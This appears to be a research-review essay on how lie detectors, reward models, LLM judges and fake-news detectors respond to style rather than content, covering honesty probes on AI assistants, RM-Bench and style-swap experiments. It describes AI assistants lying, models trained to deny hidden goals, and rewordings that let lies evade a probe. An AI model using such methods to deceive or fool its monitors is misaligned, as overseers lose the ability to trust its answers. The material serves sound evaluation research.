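In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a probe on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In each pair, an AI assistant has some awkward information, and a user asks a question that touches on it. The probe's AUC was 0.993 on answers from the same dataset. Cundy and Gleave then rewrote the answers to one question by hand to see what the probe was responding to.

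In one example, an assistant in a virtual museum knows that an exhibit about a company's environmental record is fabricated. A user asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's claims, and the assistant falsely answers that auditors have. The probe gave this lie a score of almost 1. When Cundy and Gleave changed "Yes" to "No" and negated the rest of the sentence, the score fell to almost 0. When they instead put the lie into casual speech, Russian or verse, the score stayed above 0.999, although the training data contained tidy English answers.

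Then they wrote a lie full of words that were common in the truthful answers, such as "unfortunately" and "avoidance". The score fell to 0.07, low enough to pass as honest. Truthful answers in this dataset often break bad news, so words for breaking bad news were associated with truthful answers. But another lie containing "currently" and "no", which were also common in truthful answers, still scored 0.9999.

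So the probe responded to both content and wording, and most style changes didn't fool it. As Cundy and Gleave stress, this was a subjective analysis of a single example, so it can't show how often a disguise would work. Models they trained with the detector's help also produced wordings that got low scores.

### Honest speakers can be unfamiliar too

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated this work with models of up to 405 billion parameters. When the training and test answers came from the same dataset, the probes' AUC exceeded 0.98 at every model size. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, the probes wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for every model above a billion parameters.

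The probes did worse on answers from a writer they had not been trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some probes on answers by leading commercial models and applied them to answers the monitored model had written. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the strictest thresholds flagged more than half of the truthful answers. The researchers note that the commercial models' answers were shorter and tidier.

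Changing the dataset also caused false alarms. Probes trained on MASK, a set of a thousand situations in which a model is under pressure to lie, were tested on Cundy and Gleave's data. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, the probes for the Qwen models flagged over 30% of truthful answers. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, such a probe would flag over 3,000 of 10,000 answers, of which only 90 would be lies.

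An experimenter who replaces only the liars and keeps the familiar honest speakers would miss this failure. The test set also needs honest answers from new writers and honest answers that look suspicious. Cooney and colleagues did something similar by asking models about hidden behaviours the models didn't have, so that a truthful denial looked much like a false one.

### Choosing what to hold out

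Developers should hold out from training whatever will be unfamiliar when the detector is in use. A website that checks messages from unknown chatbots needs to test its detector on held-out model families, but a company that monitors its own model has little need to, because it can train the detector on that model. Neither can know in advance why a model will lie, so both should test on lies told for motives that were not in the training data.

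Changing the subject seems to matter least, at least for the unrelated-questions detector, whose performance barely dropped. Prompts may matter more than that detector's results suggest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the training data did.

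The same paper found that different probes work best for different kinds of deception. Its best single probe improved the AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because it relies on choosing the probes after seeing the results. It still suggests that success against one kind of liar is weak evidence of success against another.

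If only the motive for lying changes between training and testing, it is the likely cause of any fall in accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues' role-playing test changed both the motive and the questions, so its 0.76 can't be attributed to motive alone. But a real liar may be new in every respect, and only a test that changes everything together can suggest how accurate the detector would be in that case. An experimenter with enough data should run both kinds of test.

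### Liars that nobody can collect

If a detector passes tests on ten held-out kinds of liar, and those ten are a random sample of all kinds, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about a quarter of the rest. In practice the sample is never random, because researchers pick liars they can easily produce and confidently label. The lies that worry them most would come from very capable models that have acquired hidden aims in training and lie strategically to protect them.

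Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need because they can't confidently label a model as deceptive or honest. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. In either case, a detector that doesn't flag the claim is right, but the experimenter counts a miss. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they claimed. Some of the poor results on trained liars may therefore reflect wrong labels rather than weak detectors.

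The same doubt can also excuse a detector that has failed. In one case, *Telling FIBS* argues that its probe was working properly because the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal it had been trained to deny. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe classified the denials with an AUC of 0.93. This result supports the explanation, but adding the example also made the test easier.

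Cooney and colleagues tried to make their labels reliable by discarding any answer where the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked that some of the beliefs affected answers to new kinds of question. In translation tasks and similar tests, their two sets of gender models acted on the belief 60% and 78% of the time. But discarding answers this way favours detectors that read the reasoning. A language model that did so scored 0.82 on the trained lies, the highest of the four detectors, and they attribute part of its lead to the selection.

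They suggest contests in which one team builds lying models and another tries to catch them, ideally with the liars trained against the detectors. Smith and colleagues consider several proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. In a contest, the team that builds the liars still has to prove that they are lying, so it can only enter models whose lies some method can already expose.

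## Crossing correctness with style in RM-Bench

An experimenter can run a style swap without any deceivers, by writing each of a set of ordinary right and wrong answers in several styles and checking whether the judge still prefers the right ones. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to reward models, the judges that developers use to train language models on human preferences.

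### How a reward model learns

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number, its reward. It learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. If the better answer gets the reward *r*₁ and the worse one *r*₂, the model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the better one is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Training raises this probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers then train a language model to write answers that get high rewards, or they generate several answers with the model and keep the one with the highest reward.

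OpenAI's verifier also learned from pairs, but its labels recorded which solution was correct, whereas a reward model's labels usually record which answer people preferred, for whatever reason. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which the preferred answer was the longer one in 56 to 63% of pairs in public datasets. This mild imbalance produced a strong link between length and reward in reward models trained on such data.

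### Nine comparisons for each prompt

Earlier tests of reward models often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write both answers for most of their prompts. For maths and code, they sampled its answers repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong. For general chat, they had it insert a factual error into a right answer, and people checked the results. The exception is a set of 284 harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong answers, so a reward model could still use authorship as a clue.

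GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. Liu and colleagues had it remove the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Each prompt then has three right answers and three wrong ones, which gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
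|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The reward model gets a comparison right if it gives the correct answer a higher reward than the incorrect one. *Normal accuracy* is the average over the three cells where both answers have the same style. *Easy accuracy* is the average over the three cells where the correct answer is more elaborate, and *hard accuracy* is the average over the three where the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

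Liu and colleagues illustrate the matrix with a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 on the chat prompts. There are 183 of these, so each kind of accuracy rests on 549 comparisons. (One table in the paper lists 129 chat prompts, but the published scores only fit 183.)

| Comparisons | Accuracy | Number right, out of 549 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 512 |
| Normal | 72.1% | 396 |
| Hard | 18.6% | 102 |

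This model picks the right answer nearly three times out of four when the two answers match in style, but it does much worse than chance when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

Easy comparisons correspond to the matched condition in the worked model and hard ones to the swapped condition, except that style here points the same way every time instead of 95% of the time. The 75-point gap then equals the share of mixed-style comparisons that FsfairX decides by style. If FsfairX decided 75% of these by style and judged the rest with its normal accuracy of 72%, it would score 93% on easy comparisons and 18% on hard ones, almost exactly what Liu and colleagues measured.

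A reward model probably gives elaborate answers a bonus that is usually larger than its penalty for a factual error, rather than checking the content of some answers and ignoring it in others. Liu and colleagues give an example from another reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat, which mentions quantum superposition, got a reward of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised the reward by 0.19, to 4.66.

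FsfairX relies on style more than the worked model would predict. In that model, training pushes a judge towards a tell only if the tell is more reliable than the judge's own reading. The longer answer is preferred in about 60% of pairs, so length is less reliable than reading with 72% accuracy. FsfairX may rely on style more than predicted because most training pairs differ only modestly in length, while the average correct chat answer in RM-Bench grows from 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 351 when it becomes detailed. A small bonus per word would be harmless on ordinary pairs but decisive when one answer is nine times as long as the other.

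### The results in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows three of them, with scores averaged over chat, maths, code and safety.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

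The Skywork model had the highest overall average, 70.1%. The paper's headline result is the same model's hard accuracy, 46.6%. The abstract calls this figure the average performance of leading models, which makes them sound worse than they were.

SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy of the 20 best models, but it tends to favour short, plain answers. On harmful requests, it was right in 95.7% of hard comparisons and only 46.7% of easy ones. A developer who looked only at hard accuracy would mistake SOLAR for the judge least affected by style. "Hard" comparisons are only hard for a judge that favours elaborate answers, so the difference between easy and hard accuracy, including its sign, is more informative than either figure alone.

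The gap also varies with the subject. internlm2-7b-reward had almost the same normal accuracy in maths (71.6%) and chat (72.3%), but its gap was 9 points in maths and 73 in chat. This may be partly because the maths answers differ less in length. The average correct one grows only from 319 tokens to 500 in its detailed version. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the Skywork model's gap was about 60 points in both subjects.

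The rewriting did not fully separate style from correctness either. The detailed wrong answers in chat are about 16% longer on average than the detailed right ones, so a judge that favours longer answers loses some accuracy even on the normal comparisons. In the printed code example, both detailed versions of the wrong answer, with and without Markdown, include the false claim that Python's rounding function rounds halves away from zero. The concise version leaves this out, so a careful judge has one more error to catch in the detailed versions.

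Since a language model can learn whatever its judge rewards, Liu and colleagues tested whether scores on RM-Bench correlated with the performance of language models trained with four of the reward models. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for an earlier benchmark, but with so few reward models this is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07).

### Newer reward models

The 2024 scores are out of date for the best reward models. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M at 96% on RM-Bench, a second-hand figure collected from leaderboards. If it is the usual average of easy, normal and hard accuracy, the hard accuracy must be at least 88%, because the other two can't exceed 100%. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of this series selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, and that the resulting models were the most robust to length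 and formatting on RM-Bench.

Reward models trained on less data still have large gaps between easy and hard accuracy, which an overall average can hide. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changes how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer. With the small Phi-3.5-mini model, this raised the overall average from 58.0% to 59.8%, but easy accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2% while hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. The model became somewhat better at telling right from wrong when styles matched (66.0%, up from 60.2%), but also much more dependent on style. The best AdaJudge model, built on Qwen3-8B, had a higher average than a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters but lower hard accuracy (43.0% compared with 50.0%).

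Wang and colleagues tried to train away the preference for style without collecting new data. They first trained a reward model on a public preference dataset. For every training pair, they estimated how weighting it more heavily would change the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. From these estimates they calculated weights that should make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and retrained the model with them. A second version set separate goals for each subject. The results are averages over five training runs of Gemma 2 9B.

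| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Reweighted, one goal per difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |
| Reweighted, separate goals by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 29.4 |

The first version closed well over half of the gap. It gained 14.2 points on hard comparisons and lost 14.0 on easy ones, while normal accuracy fell slightly. So the model favoured elaborate answers less but was no better at finding errors. If it had learned to judge content instead of style, it should have gained more on the hard comparisons than it lost on the easy ones. The second version did gain more than it lost, but it closed less of the gap, and its accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points.

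### Style preferences in general-purpose judges

Many developers use an ordinary language model as a judge by asking it which of two answers is better. Soumik (2026) measured the biases of five such judges in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same name by Thakur and colleagues). Some test pairs presented the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and others paired an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long. The judges could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict on all of these pairs.

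Each score below is the share of verdicts for the Markdown (or longer) answer minus the share for the other answer. Zero means no preference, and 1 means the judge always picked the Markdown (or longer) answer.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
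| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Newer models have since replaced all five, so these figures may not hold for judges in use today. They do show that length and formatting are separate preferences, since Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured Markdown but slightly favoured shorter answers. RM-Bench's hard accuracy combines the two, because two of its three cells compare a concise right answer with a longer wrong one, which uses Markdown in one cell and plain text in the other.

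Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the difference is too large for readability alone to explain.

A judge that strongly prefers one style when two answers are equally good might use style only to break ties, so this preference doesn't show that it would accept a wrong answer because of its formatting. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so content also affected their verdicts. RM-Bench is more relevant to oversight because it sets style against correctness.

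Soumik also tried several prompting methods for reducing bias. One combined a marking scheme with step-by-step reasoning, and asked for the verdict twice with the answers in opposite orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. People's preferences depend partly on style, so better agreement helps predict what they will like but isn't evidence that a judge checks the truth better.

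### When restyling the answers changed little

Style is an obvious possible cause when a judge does badly on unfamiliar writers. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on high-school students' exam answers. Experts and four language models marked 224 answers to 14 maths problems, using the same marking schemes. Experts also marked another 224 answers that language models had written in the role of a student.

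A mark at least two points away from the expert's counted as a serious failure. Gemini 3 Pro had serious failures on 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the model-written ones. The other three judges also did worse on the students' answers. Unclear marking schemes don't seem to be the reason, because a second human marker who regraded 50 of the students' answers never differed from the first by two points or more.

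Mao and colleagues then took 72 student answers that the judge had seriously misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judge still seriously misgraded 64 of the 72 (88.9%) and gave only two exactly the right mark, which suggests that untidy presentation had not caused most of the failures.

Even the eight improvements may overstate the effect of style. Mao and colleagues picked these answers because the judge had failed on them, and a judge whose marks vary between attempts would do better on some of them the second time, even without rewriting. They don't report having the judge regrade the original answers for comparison.

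The experiment could also have missed some of style's influence. Language models had already transcribed and corrected the handwritten answers, which may have removed part of the students' style. The rewriting may also have repaired gaps in the reasoning. A higher mark would then be justified, but Mao and colleagues would still compare it with the expert's mark for the original. And since the judge had marked all 72 answers wrongly, the test can't show whether it marked other answers correctly only because of their style.

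Mao and colleagues suggest that students reason in ways that language models predict poorly. They report that a small language model found the students' faulty steps much harder to predict than the faulty steps in model-written answers, and that restyling the students' steps did not make them easier to predict. The four examples they print suggest a simpler cause, that the judge marked too generously. In one, a student made a mistake in the first lines of algebra and then worked correctly with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro identified the same mistake but gave 11 because it awarded credit for the later steps, so it differed from the expert only over how many marks to deduct.

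Without the rewriting test, someone could easily have taken the difference between students and models as evidence that the judge relied on familiar wording.

### Styles that the testers chose

Liu and colleagues chose to vary length and Markdown in RM-Bench, so it measures reliance only on those features. They point out that reward models have other preferences. One model they tested strongly favoured answers that contained code with no explanation, and they suspect that phrases such as "think step by step" may also earn a higher reward.

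This is a serious limitation for an oversight judge trained against a particular deceiver. Such a judge might have learned, as in the worked model, to reject solutions whose sentences start with "Note that". If RM-Bench's right and wrong answers use that phrase equally often, the habit has no effect on the gap between easy and hard. The judge could therefore have no gap on RM-Bench and still decide most cases by recognising its old opponent. A small gap shows only that the judge doesn't rely on these two features, though a large one is still evidence of a problem.

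The wrong answers also weren't written to deceive the judge. In maths and code they are GPT-4o's ordinary mistakes. In chat, GPT-4o was told to insert the errors, but nobody rewarded it for making them convincing. A deceiver trained to win the judge's approval would probably hide its errors better. In the worked model, a judge that follows style on difficult items relies on it more as the lies become subtler. The gap on RM-Bench may therefore understate how much style would matter against a skilled liar.

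Because RM-Bench is public, developers can also train towards it. Wang and colleagues did so openly, calculating their weights from the model's errors on RM-Bench. The weights also reduced bias in other Gemma 2 models, which suggests that they captured something general about the training data. But Wang and colleagues still measured success on RM-Bench, with the same two style features. They compare their results with those of SteerRM, which suppresses style-related features inside a finished reward model. SteerRM's best gain in hard accuracy was 13.2 points when its developers used RM-Bench samples to find those features, and 10.3 points in their main set-up.

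To find out whether such a model relies less on style in general, a tester would have to vary a feature that played no part in the training, such as politeness or opening words. If the concern is a particular deceiver, the tester should take the style from that deceiver's writing.

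## Exchanging the manner of honest and dishonest sources

RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, which no deceiver chose. News comes closer to the original worry, because reputable and disreputable publishers each have a recognisable manner, and a fake-news detector can learn the manner instead of judging the story. An experimenter can exchange the two manners and see whether the detector's verdicts change. Psychologists have done something similar with people by comparing liars who look honest with liars who look shifty.

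### Real news in tabloid style, fake news in CNN's

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake articles in the style of CNN. The prompt named the publisher and gave no other guidance on style.

The experiments used three collections of articles, each half real and half fake. PolitiFact has 450 articles on politics, Labeled Unreliable News (LUN) has 7,500 on politics, and GossipCop has 7,916 on celebrities. A fifth of each collection served as the test set. Ten of the 13 detectors were trained on the rest. The other three were general-purpose language models, which were given only the article and asked whether it was real or fake.

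The scores are macro-F1. For one class, F1 is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of articles the detector correctly puts in that class, *FP* the number it wrongly puts there, and *FN* the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the real and fake classes. On balanced data, random guessing scores about 50%, and giving every article the same verdict scores 33%.

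| Detector | PolitiFact, original → swapped | GossipCop, original → swapped | LUN, original → swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned language model) | 86.3 → 74.6 | 73.8 → 71.0 | 83.7 → 53.3 |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned language model) | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| SAFE (older type of neural network) | 79.9 → 71.1 | 70.6 → 67.7 | 79.5 → 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (no training on the task) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
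| LLaMA2-13B (no training on the task) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

All 13 detectors did worse on the swapped articles in all three collections. The ten trained ones lost 3 to 6 points on GossipCop, 9 to 15 on PolitiFact and 13 to 32 on LUN.

The three general-purpose models can't have learned a tell from these collections, yet they lost between 9 and 38 points. They probably already associated a lurid style with false news, much as the off-the-shelf judges in Khan and colleagues' debates favoured longer arguments. LLaMA2's 25.8% on GossipCop is lower than a constant verdict would score, so it was wrong about more than half of the articles, as a judge that mostly goes by style should be after a swap. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

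The PolitiFact figures are less certain than the others because the test set has only 90 articles. DeBERTa's fall of 11.7 points is about ten articles, and the standard error is roughly 3.6 points for its original score and 4.6 for its swapped one. Wu and colleagues averaged the trained detectors' scores over ten runs, but that doesn't reduce this uncertainty because each run used the same 90 articles.

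### Why the same detector lost 30 points and 3

DeBERTa lost 30.3 points on LUN but only 2.9 on GossipCop. The architecture and the rewriting prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the articles or their labels.

One likely reason is that LUN labels articles by their publisher. Its categories of unreliable news are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which sound more like types of website than the results of checking individual stories. PolitiFact and GossipCop take their names from fact-checking sites, so at least some of their labels probably rest on checks of particular stories. When the label depends on the publisher, anything that identifies the publisher, including house style, predicts the label. A detector that checked the facts would be scored as wrong whenever it accepted an accurate article from an unreliable site.

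Wu and colleagues also blame the distinctive styles of LUN's satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which encourage a detector to rely on style. They say that no publisher appears in both the training and the test articles, but they also describe splitting LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers on both sides. With a random split, a detector could do well on the original test articles by recognising publishers it had seen in training.

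The small fall on GossipCop doesn't show that DeBERTa relied less on style there, because the loss also depends on how informative style is, as in the worked model. Suppose a detector follows style on a third of articles. The swap lowers its accuracy by 30 points if style agrees with the label 95% of the time, but by only about 3 points if style agrees 55% of the time. The lower figure is plausible for GossipCop because even reliable celebrity news tends to sound like gossip. GPT-3.5 may also have had little to change when it rewrote celebrity gossip in a tabloid's style.

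A detector that still does well after the swap isn't necessarily checking facts either. These detectors read only the article and can't look anything up, so DeBERTa can't check whether an actor really got divorced. Its 71% on the swapped GossipCop articles may come from topics, names and typical kinds of claim, which stay the same when the style changes.

### True news that the detectors rejected

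The swap also included two more publishers, the British tabloid *The Sun* for real articles and *The New York Times* for fake ones. This gave four combinations. RoBERTa's scores on LUN were:

| | Fake news in CNN's style | Fake news in *The New York Times*'s style |
|---|---|---|
| **Real news in the *National Enquirer*'s style** | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| **Real news in *The Sun*'s style** | 68.3 | 69.5 |

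Changing which newspaper's style the fake articles used changed the score by about one point, while changing which tabloid's style the real articles used changed it by 16. Both scores in the CNN column are for the same fake articles, so the 16-point difference must come from real articles that RoBERTa rejected in one tabloid's style and accepted in the other's.

On LUN, a good part of the drop in performance evidently came from true news that the detector rejected because it sounded like a tabloid, although the paper's title and main example are about disguised fake news that a detector misses. Wu and colleagues report only combined scores, so the exact balance between false acceptances and false rejections is unknown.

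### The missing control

People wrote the original articles, and GPT-3.5 rewrote them for the swap. The articles therefore changed in style and also became machine-written, so the fall in accuracy mixes the effects of both changes.

An example from Wu and colleagues' training data shows that rewriting an article to change its style can change other features too. They had GPT-3.5 use an "objective and professional" tone to rewrite an article labelled fake. The original was missing most of its apostrophes, perhaps lost when it was collected from the web, and GPT-3.5 restored several of them. If fake articles in a collection lack apostrophes more often than real ones, a detector could learn to treat missing apostrophes as a sign that an article is fake, and rewriting in any style would remove that sign.

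The control is a matched rewrite. GPT-3.5 would also rewrite real news in CNN's style and fake news in the *National Enquirer*'s, so that every article in the comparison had gone through the same machine. Then:

loss from rewriting = score on originals − score on matched rewrites

loss from style = score on matched rewrites − score on swapped rewrites

DeBERTa scored 83.7 on the LUN originals and 53.3 on the swapped rewrites. Wu and colleagues didn't test it on matched rewrites, so the results don't show how much of the 30-point loss came from style. If it scored 80 on matched rewrites, style would account for nearly 27 of the lost points. If it scored 70, style would account for fewer than 17, and close to half of the loss would have another cause.

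GPT-3.5 rewrote the real articles in the style of each tabloid, so machine rewriting alone can't explain the 16-point difference between the two on LUN. The difference could still come from content, for instance if GPT-3.5 invented more lurid details when it imitated the *National Enquirer*. On the other two collections, the choice of tabloid changed RoBERTa's score by only about 2 points, so there is much less reason to attribute its losses there to style.

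A matched rewrite wouldn't be a perfect control, because an article that already sounds like CNN needs fewer changes to fit CNN's style than a tabloid story does. The matched articles would therefore get a lighter rewrite than the swapped ones. Experimenters can partly correct for this by rewriting an article into another style and then back into its original one.

Rewriting can also change whether an article is true. In the same example, the original headline claims that the police had "busted" a president's daughter, while the rewritten one mentions only "recent activities" that "raise concerns". The headline no longer makes the false claim, but the article is still labelled as fake. This problem is hard to separate from the change of style, because sober writing avoids strong claims.

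Wu and colleagues checked for such changes by having GPT-3.5 extract the central claim from one version of an article and decide whether the other version supported it. GPT-3.5 judged that it did in 86 to 89% of cases. The remaining 11 to 14% may not all be real changes, because GPT-3.5 may fail to find a claim even in the article it came from. GPT-3.5 was also checking its own rewrites, and the check covered only the objective-tone rewrites used for training, not the ones in publishers' styles used for the test.

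Errors on this scale could explain a 3-point fall but not a 30-point one. A detector that ignored style and was right 74% of the time would appear to lose 2.9 points if the rewriting had reversed the truth of 6% of the articles. DeBERTa's result on GossipCop is therefore consistent with it ignoring style.

### Training for the same verdict in every style

To make a detector less dependent on style, Wu and colleagues trained one, called SheepDog, to give the same verdict on an article and on restyled versions of it. For every training article, GPT-3.5 wrote one version in a reliable-sounding tone ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and one in an unreliable-sounding tone ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). Training then minimised the sum of three errors:

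total error = verdict error + style error + fault error

The verdict error measures how far the detector's prediction for the original article is from the correct label. The style error measures how far its predictions for the two restyled versions are from its prediction for the original. Without the verdict error, the detector could bring the style error to zero by calling everything real. The fault error comes from a side task, in which the detector predicts which of four faults an article has, such as biased opinion or a lack of credible sources. GPT-3.5 labelled the faults in the fake articles.

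The table shows how much each part contributed on the swapped articles, starting from the ordinary RoBERTa detector.

| Training | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| With faults, no restyled articles | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| With restyled articles, no faults | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| SheepDog (both) | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the restyled articles. It was very large on LUN, but on PolitiFact SheepDog beat the best of the other 13 detectors by 3.4 points, or about three articles out of 90. SheepDog's score still fell by 7.4 points on both PolitiFact and LUN when the styles were swapped.

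More surprisingly, SheepDog also beat RoBERTa on the *original* LUN articles, scoring 93.0 to RoBERTa's 82.1. If style had been a useful guide to the label there, a detector that stopped using it should have done slightly worse, as Wang and colleagues' reweighted reward models did on easy comparisons. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to unfamiliar publishers in the test set, whose styles RoBERTa had not learned. The random split makes it doubtful that those publishers were unfamiliar. SheepDog also trained on three versions of each article instead of one, and the more varied training text might have helped by itself.

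This kind of training has a drawback if the rewriting changes the content. When GPT-3.5 drops a false claim and the detector is still trained to give the same verdict, the detector learns to ignore the removal of false claims, but an overseer would want it to respond to them.

### Styles the detector has not met

SheepDog's test articles were fairly similar to its training articles. GPT-3.5 wrote the restyled articles in both sets, and a "sensational" article is probably much like one in the style of the *National Enquirer*. The detector could have learned to ignore these particular styles without learning to ignore style in general.

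Wu and colleagues trained four versions of SheepDog, each with one fixed pair of tones, and present the results as evidence of stability. On the swapped LUN articles, however, the two versions with the "sensational" tone scored about 86, and the two with the "emotionally triggering" tone about 77. Part of the robustness therefore depended on training with a tone close to the one in the test. Much of it still carried over to a less similar tone, since 77 is far above RoBERTa's 52.5. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, the choice of tone made little difference.

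Changing the model that restyled the training articles mattered less. SheepDog scored 85.6 on LUN with GPT-3.5 and 81.9 with LLaMA2, so it was not just learning to ignore GPT-3.5's style.

As with lie detectors, an experimenter should hold some styles out of training, including at least one unlike anything in the training data, such as a personal letter or a police report.

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, argue that a detector may memorise the effects of a fixed set of rewriting prompts. Their method, AdStyle, therefore adds new prompts in each round of training, starting from SheepDog's. A language model is given the earlier prompts, with a score for how badly each confused the detector, and proposes others. The researchers select prompts that confuse the detector, differ from one another and preserve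 the articles' meaning, then train the detector on the rewritten articles.

For testing, they again used GPT-3.5 to rewrite articles in the styles of the four publishers that Wu and colleagues had used. They report that AdStyle beat every text-based detector they compared it with, on both rewritten and original articles.

The search may miss the most revealing prompts, though. It scores each prompt by |0.5 − AUC|, where lower is better, so it favours prompts that bring the detector close to chance. A prompt that made the detector wrong nearly every time, with an AUC of 0.1, would score as poorly as one that left it right nearly every time, with an AUC of 0.9. Park and colleagues penalise reversed verdicts because they assume the prompt must have damaged the content. But a clean style swap also reverses the verdicts of a detector that relies on style. Somebody would have to read the rewritten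 articles to tell the two cases apart.

### Liars who look honest

People also judge honesty by manner, and they do it badly. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine puts their average accuracy across experiments at just under 54%. He attributes much of this poor performance to demeanour, the overall impression of honesty that a person gives. He describes 11 behaviours and impressions that together make someone seem honest but have little to do with whether they are.

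*Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) distinguishes demeanour, cues and content. A cue is a single behaviour an observer can count or time, such as the number of details in a story. Content is what the details mean and whether they fit the known facts. So a judge who counts a debater's quotes is using a cue, and one who asks whether the quotes support the answer is judging content.

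Single cues are weak evidence that a person is lying. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, compared four reviews of the research. A higher-pitched voice was one of only two cues consistently associated with lying, but the estimated difference in pitch between lies and truths fell from 2.26 standard deviations in a 1981 review to 0.21 in a much larger 2003 review. If pitch is normally distributed, a judge using pitch alone would be right about 54% of the time at a difference of 0.21, and the difference for eye contact was smaller still, at 0.01.

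In 2011, Levine and seven colleagues published experiments comparing matched and mismatched speakers. The matched speakers were truth-tellers who seemed honest and liars who seemed dishonest, while the mismatched speakers were awkward truth-tellers and smooth liars. Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that almost everyone judges matched speakers correctly, but most judges make the same mistake about a mismatched speaker.

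This is the human version of the matched and swapped conditions, and it shows how average accuracy can be near 50% despite large effects. Suppose judges believe honest-looking people 75% of the time and dishonest-looking people 25% of the time, whatever they say. They will be right about 75% of the statements by matched speakers and 25% of those by mismatched speakers. If 58% of speakers are matched, overall accuracy is 54%.

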